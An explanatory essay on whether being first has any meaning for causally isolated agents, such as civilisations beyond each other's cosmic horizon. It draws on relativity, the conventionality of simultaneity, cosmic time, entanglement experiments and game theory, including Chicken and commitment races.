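# Whether Being First Means Anything Among Causally Isolated Agents

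## What is causal isolation, and what could "first" mean?

Agents are causally isolated when none of them can affect any other, either for a period or forever. An agent, in the broad sense that economists and philosophers use, is anything that chooses among options to achieve a goal, so a person, a bee or a country can be an agent. Most agents are not isolated. They talk, trade and get in each other's way, and it is usually clear what being first means and why it helps. For example, the first person to sit in an empty seat gets to use it.

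Suppose two civilisations live in galaxies so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Each knows enough astronomy to think that the other probably exists, and each has thought about how they would settle a conflict. Each has also recorded that it was the first to claim the better side of any such settlement, and that the other should therefore give way. The obvious way to decide which record is right is to ask which claim has the earlier date, but nobody will ever be able to compare the dates. Even if one claim were earlier, it is unclear why an agent who could never have learned this should give anything up because of it. Whether anyone was first is therefore a separate question from whether being first should change what anyone does, and both depend on how thorough the isolation is and on what "first" means.

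### Grades of isolation

Temporary isolation is common. Two people who write down their answers in separate rooms are isolated until somebody opens a door. Fourny (2020), in *Games in Minkowski Spacetime*, puts one player, Alice, on Earth and the other, Bob, on Mars. Light takes several minutes to make the trip and nothing travels faster, so if each decides before news of the other's decision can arrive, neither decision can have influenced the other. Only these two decisions are isolated from each other. Alice and Bob may have talked the day before and can compare notes an hour later, so they have a common language, perhaps some agreed rules, and a time when somebody can check who did what.

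Permanent isolation comes from the expansion of the universe. The distances between groups of galaxies are growing at an accelerating rate, so light leaving today for a sufficiently distant galaxy will never arrive. Cosmologists call this limit the event horizon. Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, puts it at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched light on its way here) and notes that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. Astronomers can still see light those galaxies emitted long ago, but nobody here will ever see them as they are now. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, describes the same boundary as the limit of what we can affect. It is now 16.5 billion light years away, and the region inside it holds less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe. About three more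 galaxies become unreachable every year. Ord calculates that in roughly 150 billion years, no gravitationally bound group of galaxies will be able to affect any other.

Two civilisations are causally isolated, in the sense used here, only if neither can ever affect the other. Suppose that a civilisation in one of those receding galaxies switched on a beacon billions of years ago, and the light reaches Earth tonight. The builders have affected people on Earth, although no reply can ever reach their descendants. This one-way contact would give the builders a good claim to have been first. Civilisations must be farther apart to rule out contact in either direction for the whole of history. Ord finds that two places more than 62.9 billion light years apart can never affect each other, however early a signal set out.

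Causal isolation can also be partial. Two civilisations 25 billion light years apart today are each beyond the other's horizon, yet on Ord's figures a ship from each, travelling at close to the speed of light, could meet in the middle. The crews could compare records and perhaps settle who had staked a claim first. They could not send the answer home, because by then their homes would be too far away for light to reach.

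All of this assumes that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord warns that the limits may not hold otherwise, and Davis mentions recent hints that dark energy, the name for whatever drives the acceleration, may vary over time. We can therefore be only as confident that the isolation is permanent as we are in the standard cosmological model. If the expansion slowed down, some isolation that now looks permanent would end, though only after many billions of years.

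Agents in separate universes would be completely isolated from each other. In *Concluding Perspective*, the astronomer Rees describes theories in which many universes sprout from separate big bangs into disjoint regions of space-time, but he says there is not yet good reason to trust them. *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) allows one exception to this isolation. If universes are like bubbles, every bubble but our own is beyond all observational tests unless bubbles have collided.

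*Is Many Likelier than Few*, a paper on how observers should reason from their own existence, suggests that observers beyond the event horizon might, for practical purposes, as well live in a disconnected universe. That seems right about influence but less clearly right about resemblance. Galaxies on either side of an event horizon came out of the same big bang and, as far as anyone can tell, obey the same physics. Some of them also share a causal past, meaning that some earlier event could have affected both. Friedman, Kaiser and Gallicchio (2013), in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events*, calculated that two quasars (the bright cores of distant galaxies) on opposite sides of the sky have no shared causal past since the end of inflation if both have redshifts of 3.65 or more. Inflation is the burst of very rapid expansion that many cosmologists place at the start of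 the universe. Agents who share a causal past could have inherited a common habit of thought, or a common rule about who goes first. Without that past, they would have to arrive at the same rule independently.

Rees goes from galaxies too faint for today's telescopes to galaxies whose light will arrive only in the remote future, then to galaxies whose light will never arrive, and finally to galaxies in other universes. He sees no step at which they stop being real, though he concedes that some people may call the argument a slippery slope. If he is right, there can be facts about what an isolated agent did, such as "they dug a canal". A claim of priority, such as "they dug a canal before we did", also requires a relation between two civilisations, and both could be real without being related in that way.

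### What isolation leaves in place

Causally isolated agents can't influence each other, but they can still have well-founded beliefs about each other. Ord reports that cosmologists generally expect the pattern of galaxies to continue beyond every horizon much as it does within it. They receive no signals from there, so they infer this from what they see nearby. A civilisation could likewise infer that if there are agents elsewhere, some of them have rivals, run short of resources and know arithmetic.

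Sometimes an isolated agent could go further and predict another agent's particular choice. Suppose two strangers enter the same sum into two calculators of the same model, one in Lisbon and one in Osaka. Anyone who knows this and sees the Lisbon display also knows what the Osaka display shows. Neither calculator has affected the other; the displays match because of the shared design and arithmetic. Similarly, an agent could predict the choice of another agent that reasons like it, or of a quite different agent if it had a good enough model of how that agent decides. But such a prediction can be wrong, and an isolated agent will never find out.

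### Four senses of "first"

Temporal priority means being earlier in time. If one cousin posts a birthday card to their grandmother on Monday and another posts one on Tuesday, the one who posted on Monday has temporal priority, even if both cards arrive on Thursday and neither cousin hears about the other's.

An agent has informational priority over another when the other knows its choice before choosing. Somebody who leaves a jacket on the window seat has informational priority over the next person to walk in. Choosing earlier doesn't always give an agent informational priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two competing firms planning marketing campaigns, one of which commits to its plan months before the other. If neither knows the other's plan when it decides, game theorists treat the two firms as moving simultaneously.

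Logical priority is stranger, though people rely on it all the time. Agent A has logical priority over agent B when B takes A's choice as given in its reasoning, regardless of which of them chooses first. For example, a father making a sandwich tonight leaves out the tomato because his daughter would pick it out tomorrow. She chooses after he does, but he starts from what she will do to work out what he should do.

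Conventional priority means being treated as first under a rule that the parties share. At unmarked junctions in much of Europe, the car coming from the right goes first, even if the other car got there sooner. A rule favouring the left would work equally well. Each driver needs to know the rule and expect the other to follow it.

The two civilisations could therefore both be right, if one meant the date and the other meant some rule. They could not mean informational priority, which isolation rules out by definition, because if Bob learns of Alice's choice from a signal before he makes his own, she has affected him. If he only predicts her choice and plans around it, she has logical priority. The remaining senses are compatible with isolation, but each raises a difficulty. Temporal priority needs an order in time between places that exchange no signals, and conventional priority needs a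 shared rule between parties who have never met. Both agents may insist on logical priority at once, each expecting the other to plan around its choice.

### A game in which coming first pays

Why would anyone want to be first badly enough to write it into the records? Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard example called Chicken. Alice and Bob drive towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. They are the players. A strategy is a player's complete plan of action, which in so short a game is just "swerve", "go straight" or a chance of each. The payoffs are numbers that express how much each player values each outcome, with Alice's first in every cell:

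| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Alice goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each player most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and each does worst in a crash. For some purposes only the ranking of the outcomes matters, so payoffs of 400, 7, 6 and 1 would work as well as 4, 3, 2 and 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the sizes of the numbers matter under uncertainty, when players have to weigh a chance of one outcome against a chance of another.

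A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. This game has two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice. In one, Alice goes straight and Bob swerves. She would drop from 4 to 3 by swerving, and he would drop from 2 to 0 by going straight. In the other, the roles are reversed. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, since either driver could go straight and get 4 instead of 3. Nor is a crash, since either could swerve and get 2 instead of 0. Alice prefers the equilibrium in which she goes straight, Bob prefers the other, and nothing in the table favours either one.

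There is one more equilibrium, and it treats the players alike. Suppose that Bob goes straight with probability p. If Alice goes straight, she gets 4 when he swerves and 0 when he does not, so she expects 4(1 − p). If she swerves, she expects 3(1 − p) + 2p, which comes to 3 − p. She is willing to leave her own choice to chance only when the two are equal:

4(1 − p) = 3 − p, and so p = 1/3.

The same calculation applies to Bob. In this mixed equilibrium, each player goes straight with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 3 − 1/3 = 8/3, and they crash with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The 1/3 can also be read as the probability each player assigns to the other going straight, in which case neither has to randomize. This is perhaps the more natural reading for players who cannot observe each other.

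Only a crash reduces the drivers' combined payoff. The total is 6 in every other cell and averages 16/3 in the mixed equilibrium, a loss of one ninth. That fraction depends on the payoffs. If a crash gave each driver −97 instead of 0, each would go straight only one time in a hundred, they would crash once in ten thousand games, and each would expect a payoff of 2.99.

Now suppose that Alice can make a commitment, a binding restriction on her own later choices. She bolts her steering wheel in place while Bob watches. Bob would now get 0 by going straight and 2 by swerving, so he swerves, and Alice gets 4. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, she is 4/3 better off, he is 2/3 worse off, and there is no crash. Bob would have liked to do the same to her, which is how a commitment race begins. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by expected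 consequences will want to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results.

Bob's decision does not depend on when Alice bolts the wheel. He swerves because he is certain that she will go straight, and he would also swerve if she had not yet bolted it but he was sure that she would. On an ordinary road, he gets that certainty by seeing what she has done.

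## Does physics say which of two isolated events came first?

In Einstein's physics, neither of two events has to be the earlier one, at least if no signal could connect them. In Newton's physics one does, because a single time runs everywhere. Newton's picture fits what it is natural to think, which is that one of two civilisations' dates must be earlier even if they can never compare them, just as one of two strangers is taller even if nobody measures them. This is why temporal priority looks like the simplest of the four kinds.

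### Einstein's clocks

Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, began by asking how anyone could compare times in two places. Somebody with a clock at A can time events beside it, and somebody with a clock at B can do the same there, but this gives only an "A time" and a "B time". To get a common time, Einstein sends a ray of light from A to B and back. It leaves when the clock at A reads t₁, reflects when the clock at B reads t₂, and returns when the clock at A reads t₃. The clocks are synchronised if

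t₂ − t₁ = t₃ − t₂,

which means that the light takes as long to go as to come back.

He then imagines a rod moving lengthwise at speed v, with a clock at each end. Each clock always agrees with the clocks of the stationary observers it passes. Observers riding on the rod apply the light test to the two clocks. According to the stationary observers, the front of the rod moves away from the light on its way out, and the rear moves toward it on its way back. If r is the length they measure for the rod and c is the speed of light, the light takes r/(c − v) to go and r/(c + v) to return. These times differ, so the riders find that the two clocks are out of step.

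Suppose r is 3 light-seconds (the distance light covers in three seconds) and the rod moves at half the speed of light. The light leaves the rear at 0, reaches the front when the clock there reads 6, and gets back when the rear clock reads 8. For the riders, light also travels at c in both directions, so it reached the front halfway through the round trip, when the rear clock read 4. Now suppose a firework goes off at each end when the clock there reads 6. The stationary observers judge the fireworks simultaneous, and the riders judge that the front one went off first. Both groups have allowed for the time light takes to reach them, and neither has made a mistake, because the laws of physics are the same for both. Einstein concluded that simultaneity has no absolute meaning.

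### When all observers agree on the order

Observers moving steadily relative to one another measure different values for the time t and the distance x between two events, but they all get the same value for the spacetime interval, c²t² − x². If the interval is positive, something slower than light could travel from one event to the other, and the events are timelike separated. If it is zero, only light could make the trip. If it is negative, nothing could, and the events are spacelike separated. An event's future light cone contains the events that a signal from it could reach, and its past light cone contains the events from which a signal could have reached it. Fourny explains that all observers agree on the order of two events if information could pass between them, and that otherwise the order depends on the observer.

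For example, suppose that Alice's civilisation stakes its claim at event A. Bob's stakes a rival claim at event B, which is 4 light-years away and, by Alice's clocks, 1 year later. In years and light-years c equals 1, so the interval is 1 − 16 = −15 and the claims are spacelike separated. An observer who travels from A towards B at speed v finds that the time from A to B is

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

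| Observer's velocity towards B | Time from A to B |
|---|---|
| −c/2 (moving away from B) | 3.46 years |
| 0 | 1 year |
| c/4 | 0 |
| c/2 | −1.15 years |
| 0.9c | −5.96 years |

At c/4, the bracket is 1 − 4/4 = 0 and the claims are simultaneous. At c/2, it is 1 − 4/2 = −1 and γ is about 1.15, so Bob's claim comes about 1.15 years before Alice's. Bob's lead grows without limit as the speed approaches c, so a fast enough traveller would find that Bob was first by a thousand years.

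The same formula shows why all observers agree on the order when a signal could pass between the events. Since γ is always positive, the order can reverse only if vx/c² is greater than t, which requires v to be greater than c²t/x. Observers must travel slower than light, so this is possible only when x is greater than ct, meaning that light could not have covered the distance in the time. If Bob had staked his claim 5 years after Alice instead of 1, the bracket would be 5 − 4v/c, which is positive at every speed below c, so all observers would agree that she came first.

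Over large distances, even a modest speed changes which events count as simultaneous. If one person walks past another at one metre per second towards the Andromeda galaxy, roughly 2.5 million light-years away, the events there that count as simultaneous with their meeting differ by about three days between the two.

Alice and Bob's claims are isolated only for a while, because a message could follow a few years later. If two civilisations can never affect each other, every event in one history is spacelike separated from every event in the other, so nothing either does comes definitely before anything the other does. Somebody could still put everything that happened in both into a single list, and the list would have a first entry. In *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, Fourny (2019) draws up such lists for decisions scattered through space and time, and warns against confusing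 the order of the list with the partial order of spacetime. For one set of six decisions, he gives three different lists, all compatible with which decisions could have affected which.

### Ages at a meeting

Each agent's own elapsed time doesn't depend on who is observing. If a traveller's watch records three years between leaving home and arriving, everybody agrees on that reading. Could two agents find out which of them came into existence first by meeting and comparing ages?

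Suppose Alice comes into existence at event A and Bob at event B, 4 light-years away and 1 year later as measured by people who share Alice's initial motion. Someone who travels at speed v for a time t on those people's clocks ages by t√(1 − v²/c²), which is 0.6t at 0.8c. If Alice stays where she is and Bob flies to her at 0.8c, the trip takes 5 years on those clocks, so when he arrives Alice is 6 and Bob is 5 × 0.6 = 3. If instead Bob stays where he is and Alice flies to him at the same speed, she arrives aged 3 and finds him aged 4. Which of them is older when they meet therefore depends on who travels, even though each began in the same way in both cases.

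The agent who was born first can be the younger one when two agents meet, even if the order of their births is beyond dispute. Suppose Alice is born a year before Bob in the same town. She leaves at birth, flies away at 0.8c for 5 years by the town's clocks, and flies straight back at the same speed. When she returns, she is 6 and Bob is 9. All observers agree that she was born first and that she is now younger. Agents' ages at a meeting show how long each has lived, which may matter for some purposes, but they don't settle who began first.

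Permanently isolated civilisations can never meet to compare their ages. One may have lasted 9,000 years since it invented writing. But to say that another is older, somebody must first decide which moment in the other's history to compare with the first one's present, and different observers will choose different moments.

### Is a single observer's order a fact?

Observers can disagree about which of two isolated events came first, but so far each observer's own order has been treated as definite. Some philosophers think that even one observer's order is partly a matter of choice.

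The problem of timing distant births is much older than relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conventionality of Simultaneity* recounts a story from Augustine's *Confessions*, written in 397. To discredit astrology, Augustine described two women, one rich and one poor, whose children were born at the same moment but led very different lives. The births were judged simultaneous because messengers who left each house at the birth met at the midpoint. This reasoning works only if the messengers travelled equally fast, and Einstein's test likewise assumes that light travels equally fast in both directions.

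Nobody can check that assumption without already having synchronised clocks at both ends. Suppose that a light signal leaves Earth at noon, reflects off a probe on Mars, and returns at 12:40. Einstein's rule puts the reflection at 12:20. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach replaced the rule with a more general one, in which the reflection happens at

t₁ + ε(t₂ − t₁),

where t₁ and t₂ are now the times of departure and return on Earth, and ε is any number between 0 and 1. Einstein's choice is ε = 1/2. With ε = 1/4 the reflection happens at 12:10, and light travels faster on the way out than on the way back. Reichenbach and Adolf Grünbaum argued that only a possible causal influence could give a non-conventional reason to deny that two events were simultaneous. No influence could connect the reflection with anything that happened on Earth between noon and 12:40, so any moment in between would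 do.

Physicists have proposed ways to measure the one-way speed of light and so fix ε. In one, an explosion halfway between A and B throws out two particles of equal mass, which should reach A and B simultaneously by the conservation of momentum. Wesley Salmon replied that the usual law of momentum already refers to one-way speeds, so the argument is circular. Other proposals have the same problem. Anyone can reset the clocks to another value of ε and redescribe the whole procedure in unfamiliar equations without contradicting any observation.

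Malament (1977), in *Causal Theories of Time and the Conventionality of Simultaneity*, argued that the causal facts leave no such freedom. He asked which simultaneity relations could be defined using only the path of one unaccelerated observer and the facts about which pairs of events a signal could connect. The relation had to sort events into groups of mutually simultaneous events and link some event on the observer's path to one elsewhere, without linking everything to everything. Only Einstein's relation meets these conditions. A rule with ε = 1/4 fails because reversing time turns 1/4 into 3/4 without changing which events a signal could connect, so the facts Malament allowed cannot single out either value.

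Some critics object to this indifference to the direction of time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Discussion of Malament's Theorem*, the proof would not work if spacetime had a built-in distinction between past and future. Ben-Yami (2006), in *Causality and temporal order in special relativity*, argues that Malament should have used Reichenbach's causal relation. With that relation, the uniqueness result no longer follows, though Ben-Yami does not think this makes simultaneity conventional again. Grünbaum, in *David Malament and the Conventionality of Simultaneity*, relies on an earlier objection by Allen Janis. Malament's theorem gives each moving observer a single order, but the order differs from one observer to another, and Janis held that choosing among observers leaves as much freedom as choosing ε.

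The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the debate far from settled. But even if Malament is right, the two civilisations would not get an answer, because he also proved that the causal facts define no simultaneity relation if one leaves out the observer. The transformations that preserve which events a signal could connect can turn any spacelike separated pair into any other such pair, so a relation that counted one pair as simultaneous would have to count all of them as simultaneous. For any two events, such as yesterday's breakfast and today's, some sufficiently distant third event is spacelike separated from both. Both breakfasts would then be simultaneous with that event and therefore with each other, and the same would be true of every other pair of events.

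### Cosmic time

Malament's second proof depends on a spacetime that looks the same to every steadily moving observer. The actual universe contains matter, which singles out some observers. On the largest scales, matter fills space almost evenly and expands. An observer drifting with it sees much the same universe in every direction, while one moving through it finds the background radiation, a faint glow left over from the early universe, slightly warmer ahead and cooler behind. *Cosmology and Time* (2013) defines cosmic time as the time that clocks drifting with the expansion would record. Observers drifting this way all record the same cosmic history and can synchronise their observations by measuring the average density of matter or the temperature of the background radiation.

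The best argument available for thinking that one of the two claims must have come first relies on the cosmic background radiation. Each civilisation could write the radiation's temperature beside its claim. The temperature is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and falls as the universe expands, so the claim with the higher temperature has the earlier cosmic date, even if nobody will ever see both records. The temperature varies by about one part in 100,000 across the sky, and the radiation now takes roughly 100,000 years to cool by that much. If the temperature varies about as much from one galaxy to another, a reading fixes the cosmic date to within something like 100,000 years, which is easily enough to order two claims made a billion years apart.

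Some people think this restores absolute time. Wüthrich, in *The fate of presentism in modern physics* (2012), explains that in the idealised models central to cosmology, whether two events happen at the same cosmic time doesn't depend on an observer. He quotes the physicist James Jeans's 1936 conclusion that "we are free to believe that time is real". *A Critical Look at the Standard Cosmological Picture* (2013) goes further and argues that developments in cosmology over the past century require a single, objective cosmic present.

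Callender and McCoy (2017), in *Time in Cosmology*, doubt that cosmic time settles which of two isolated events came first. Cosmologists divide spacetime into slices, each representing space at one moment. Cosmic time labels the slices in one especially natural division, but infinitely many others are possible. The universe is 13.8 billion years old only according to clocks that drift with the expansion, and relativity doesn't favor those clocks over others. *Present time* (2014) dismisses any such slicing as a mere computational device.

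That dismissal seems too strong. The density of matter around an event is real, and so is the time that a drifting clock would have recorded by then. An order based on these readings is not arbitrary, and two civilisations that knew enough cosmology could both think of it. But somebody still has to choose which quantity to order events by. Everest is the highest mountain above sea level, but the summit of Chimborazo in Ecuador is farther from the centre of the Earth, and both measurements are objective and correct. An isolated civilisation that said "our claim has the earlier cosmic date" could be stating a plain fact, but it would need a further argument to conclude "we were first, and you were second".

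Cosmic time also fits the actual universe less well than the idealised one, because the models assume that matter is spread perfectly evenly and real matter forms galaxies. Callender and McCoy describe the most popular substitute, York time, which divides spacetime into slices of constant average curvature, measured by how each slice bends within the surrounding spacetime. In perfectly even models, these slices match those of cosmic time. Mathematicians have proved that York time is unique under conditions that include a finite space and no cosmological constant. But the standard cosmological model uses that constant to represent dark energy, and without dark energy distant galaxies would not stay isolated. The proof therefore doesn't cover the kind of universe in which the question arises.

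York time also assigns the same moment to the singularities inside two black holes, even if one black hole forms today and the other a million years from now. Anyone hoping that cosmology would restore everyday time would presumably not want this result.

*Not-so-Absolute Cosmic Simultaneity* proposes that a temporal relation is absolute only if it doesn't depend on events causally disconnected from the events it relates, and argues that cosmic simultaneity fails this test. In the paper's example, a trumpeter's fingers press two valves at exactly the same time. A mouse could spoil this by startling her, but it would be very odd if an alien mouse in a distant star system could make the movements no longer simultaneous without affecting her in any way. As the paper concedes, a defender of cosmic time could reject the test and let simultaneity depend on the universe as a whole. That would be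 coherent, but which of two civilisations came first could then depend on matter that never affected either of them.

Even a defender who accepts this gets an order only in universes that can be sliced into moments, and *The philosophy of causal set theory* (2023) points out that general relativity allows many universes that cannot.

In theories of eternal inflation, the rapid early expansion never stops everywhere. It stops in some regions, and each of these becomes a bubble with its own hot beginning. Civilisations in different bubbles could each date their claims from their own bubble's beginning, but "year 9 billion" in one can't be compared with "year 13 billion" in the other without knowing how the two beginnings are related in time. A common date would need a clock that also worked in the inflating space between the bubbles. York time is no help. Callender and McCoy note that during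 inflation every slice has the same curvature and the York clock seems to stop. The bubbles do belong to one spacetime, however, so two events in different bubbles would still have a definite order if a signal could pass from one to the other.

No path connects separate universes, so there is no distance x or time t between their events to put into Lorentz's formula, and no observer, however fast, for whom one event comes before the other. An event in one universe is not earlier than, later than, or simultaneous with an event in the other. Somebody could still compare how long after its own big bang each event happened, but that wouldn't make either event first, just as a scene on page 90 of one novel doesn't happen before a scene on page 120 of another.

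### An order that nobody can detect

Some philosophers believe that events have an absolute order even if no measurement reveals it. Presentists, for instance, hold that only present things exist. If what is present depended on how an observer moves, so would what exists, and the logician Kurt Gödel thought that relativising existence in this way would destroy its meaning. A presentist can respond by adding a preferred frame to special relativity, meaning one state of motion whose order of events is the true one. Moving clocks and rods would then behave in a way that makes this frame undetectable.

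No experiment could refute this, and being unable to detect something doesn't prove that it isn't there. The problem is that the preferred frame seems to play no role in physics. In *Finding "real" time in quantum mechanics*, Callender describes a common reply, that quantum mechanics gives it one.

In quantum mechanics, measurements on a pair of entangled particles can give correlated results however far apart the particles are. John Bell derived a limit on how strongly the results could be correlated if they came only from something the particles shared beforehand, and many experiments have exceeded it. One could explain the excess by supposing that the first measurement instantly influences the second, but this requires one measurement to be first even when the two are spacelike separated. The pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, in which a wave guides each particle, needs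 a preferred frame to define that order. Antoine Suarez and Valerio Scarani instead proposed Multisimultaneity, in which the order for each measurement is the one that holds in the frame of the apparatus making it.

This second proposal is testable because, if two pieces of apparatus move apart quickly enough, each measurement comes first in the frame of its own apparatus. According to Multisimultaneity, neither result could then depend on the other, and the correlations should disappear. Ordinary quantum mechanics predicts that they will remain. Stefanov, Zbinden and colleagues, including Suarez, reported the test in *Quantum correlations versus Multisimultaneity* in 2002.

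The experimenters sent the two photons of each entangled pair to devices 55 metres apart in the same building in Geneva. Inside each device, a beam splitter, similar to a half-silvered mirror, divided the light between a short path and a long one. As the experimenters adjusted the paths, the rate at which both photons were detected together rose and fell as 1 + V cos(φ₁ + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ describe the path difference in each device and V, the visibility, measures the strength of the correlation. Shared causes alone could not produce a visibility above 71%.

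Moving a real mirror fast enough would have been very difficult, so the team used sound waves travelling through glass at 2,500 metres per second. These reflect light and shift its frequency as moving mirrors would. The two waves travelled away from each other. For each measurement to come first in its own frame, the arrival times had to differ by less than vd/c², where d is the distance between the devices. This is the same term that reversed the order of Alice's and Bob's claims. Here it is 1.53 trillionths of a second, in which time light travels 0.46 millimetres. If the measurements had only needed to be out of signalling range, the arrival times could have differed by up to 183 billionths of a second.

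The team could not measure all the paths precisely enough to be sure of hitting so narrow a window, so they stretched a metre of optical fibre in steps of 0.12 millimetres, covering 3 millimetres on either side of the estimated balance point. Under multisimultaneity, the correlations should have vanished for two or three steps. They persisted at every step, with visibility at about 85%. The result was the same when the team reversed the sound waves so that each measurement came second in its own frame.

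*Entanglement and Time* argues that a sound wave can count as a moving mirror because the frequency shift of the reflected light fixes the beam splitter's speed unambiguously. Some other part of the apparatus could set the order instead. The paper adds that on theories in which measurement collapses the quantum state, the detectors are the parts that ought to move. An earlier experiment with moving detectors had already found that the correlations persist. Together, the two experiments make it hard to believe that each apparatus supplies its own order of cause and effect. They also provide a clear physical case of two events that depend on each other in some way although neither has to come first.

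The experiments do not rule out a single preferred frame. *Quantum entanglement with acousto-optic modulators*, the team's fuller account, acknowledges that Bohm's theory reproduces all the predictions of quantum mechanics and that no experiment can identify its preferred frame. So one of the two civilisations may really have staked its claim first. Someone who believes in a preferred frame could guess that it is the one in which the cosmic background radiation looks the same in every direction. The claim with the earlier cosmic date would then have come first. But neither civilisation could test this guess, even if it obtained the other's records.

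## Does game theory care about the order of moves that nobody sees?

Suppose that one of the two civilisations really did stake its claim first, by cosmic time or in some frame that no experiment can detect. According to standard game theory, this makes no difference to what either should do, as long as neither knew of the other's claim when it staked its own. Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, treat it as a general principle that the timing of unobserved moves is irrelevant. The game of Chicken is small enough that we can check this by hand.

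### Earlier moves and known moves

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded modern game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern distinguished two relations between moves. A move is anterior to another if it happens earlier. It is preliminary to another if the player making the later move knows how the earlier one turned out. A preliminary move is always anterior, since nobody can know the result of a move that hasn't happened yet, but an anterior move may not be preliminary. In poker, for example, the deal of Alice's cards is anterior to Bob's bet but not preliminary to it, because Bob bets without knowing what her cards are.

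Anteriority is transitive, meaning that if one move comes before a second, and the second before a third, the first comes before the third. Preliminarity need not be transitive. In poker, for example, Alice knows her cards when she bets, and Bob knows her bet when he makes his own, but he doesn't know her cards. He can still learn something about them, because a high bet suggests a strong hand. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this signalling. Alice may want to prevent it, which is one reason to bluff, whereas partners in bridge want to tell each other as much as possible through their bids.

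Isolation rules out signalling as well as direct observation. If Carol saw what Alice did and Bob then saw how Carol reacted, Alice would have affected Bob through Carol. So isolated agents cannot learn anything about each other's choices through a chain of moves, and only anteriority, one move coming before another in time, could still hold between their moves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took anteriority for granted, numbering the moves of a game from first to last. Observers would not all agree on such a numbering for spacelike separated moves, so it matters whether the analysis of a game depends on the numbering.

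### The same game drawn twice

Game theorists draw a game with successive moves as a tree. Play starts at the root, each branch is an action, and each path ends in a payoff for every player. Here is Chicken with Alice moving first and, as before, her payoff written first:

```
Alice ─┬─ swerve ───── Bob* ─┬─ swerve ───── 3, 3
       │                     └─ straight ─── 2, 4
       └─ straight ─── Bob* ─┬─ swerve ───── 4, 2
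                             └─ straight ─── 0, 0
```

The asterisks mark an information set, a group of positions that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Bob knows that Alice has moved but not what she did. In the other tree, Bob moves first and Alice is the one who cannot see:

```
Bob ─┬─ swerve ───── Alice* ─┬─ swerve ───── 3, 3
     │                       └─ straight ─── 4, 2
     └─ straight ─── Alice* ─┬─ swerve ───── 2, 4
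                             └─ straight ─── 0, 0
```

A strategy gives one instruction for each information set, because a player can't follow different instructions at positions that look the same to them. So each player has just two strategies in both trees, "swerve" and "go straight". The four possible pairs of strategies match the four cells of the original table, and each pair leads to the same payoffs in both trees. Whether a pair is a Nash equilibrium depends only on the strategies and the payoffs, so both trees have the same three equilibria as the original game.

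Bob's own calculation doesn't change either. He should still swerve whenever he thinks the probability p that Alice goes straight is above 1/3, whether she has already moved or has yet to move. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025) explain in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* that if an action is unobservable, the other player's decision cannot depend on what it actually was.

If we remove the asterisks from the tree in which Alice moves first, Bob sees what she does. Backward induction solves this game by starting from the last decision. If Alice has swerved, Bob gets 3 by swerving and 4 by going straight, so he goes straight. If she has gone straight, he swerves, just as he did when he saw her bolt her steering wheel. Alice can work out in advance that swerving will give her 2 and going straight will give her 4, so she goes straight, and Bob gets 2. If Bob moved first and Alice could see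 his move, he would get the 4 instead.

Seeing the move also changes the matrix. Bob can now give a separate instruction for each thing Alice might do, so he has four strategies:

| | Bob always swerves | Bob always goes straight | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Alice goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |

One of the Nash equilibria in this larger table is bad for Alice. Bob plans to go straight whatever she does, so she swerves to avoid a crash. Backward induction excludes this equilibrium because Bob would do better to swerve if he saw Alice going straight. Her advantage therefore depends on Bob seeing her move and on her being able to count on him to then act in his own interest. When her move is hidden, Bob can't respond to it, so the same argument doesn't apply.

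### What a matrix leaves out

The two trees for hidden Chicken illustrate a general result. In *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form* (1952), Frederick Thompson described four ways to redraw a tree that leave its matrix unchanged, apart from duplicate strategies. The first, the interchange of moves, allows the tree to show Bob's move before Alice's if Bob doesn't know what Alice did when he moves. Another merges consecutive decisions by the same player, a third adds a decision that affects nothing, and the last adjusts what a player knows when the player's own earlier choices already settle the matter. Thompson proved that if two finite games have the same matrix after duplicate strategies are merged, some series of these changes turns one tree into the other.

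Whether players should treat two such trees alike is a separate question. Von Neumann thought that the matrix loses nothing, because players could in principle decide before the game what they would do in every situation, leaving nothing to decide during play. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens similarly argued in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986) that the matrix contains everything rational players need.

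The larger Chicken table supports them. "Do the opposite" gives Bob 4 if Alice swerves and 2 if she goes straight, and no other strategy does better in either row. If Alice expects him to play it, she goes straight and gets 4. The matrix alone gives the same answer as backward induction, so in this example it preserves the information that Bob can see her move.

*On the Relation between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form* argues that matrices are not adequate in general. Its argument concerns players who learn or evolve. For almost all matrices, small changes to the payoffs would not change the overall pattern of these players' behaviour, but for matrices that come from trees they often would. The larger table shows one reason. When Alice goes straight, "always swerve" and "do the opposite" lead to the same ending, so Bob gets the same payoff from both, and no change to the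 payoffs in the tree can break the tie. Players who learn by trial and error have no reason to settle on either. A matrix with random payoffs would almost never contain such a tie.

This is a good reason to keep the tree when players can see some of the moves, but it doesn't make hidden order matter. In hidden Chicken, every cell of the matrix has its own ending in the tree, so the tree forces no ties, whichever player's move comes first.

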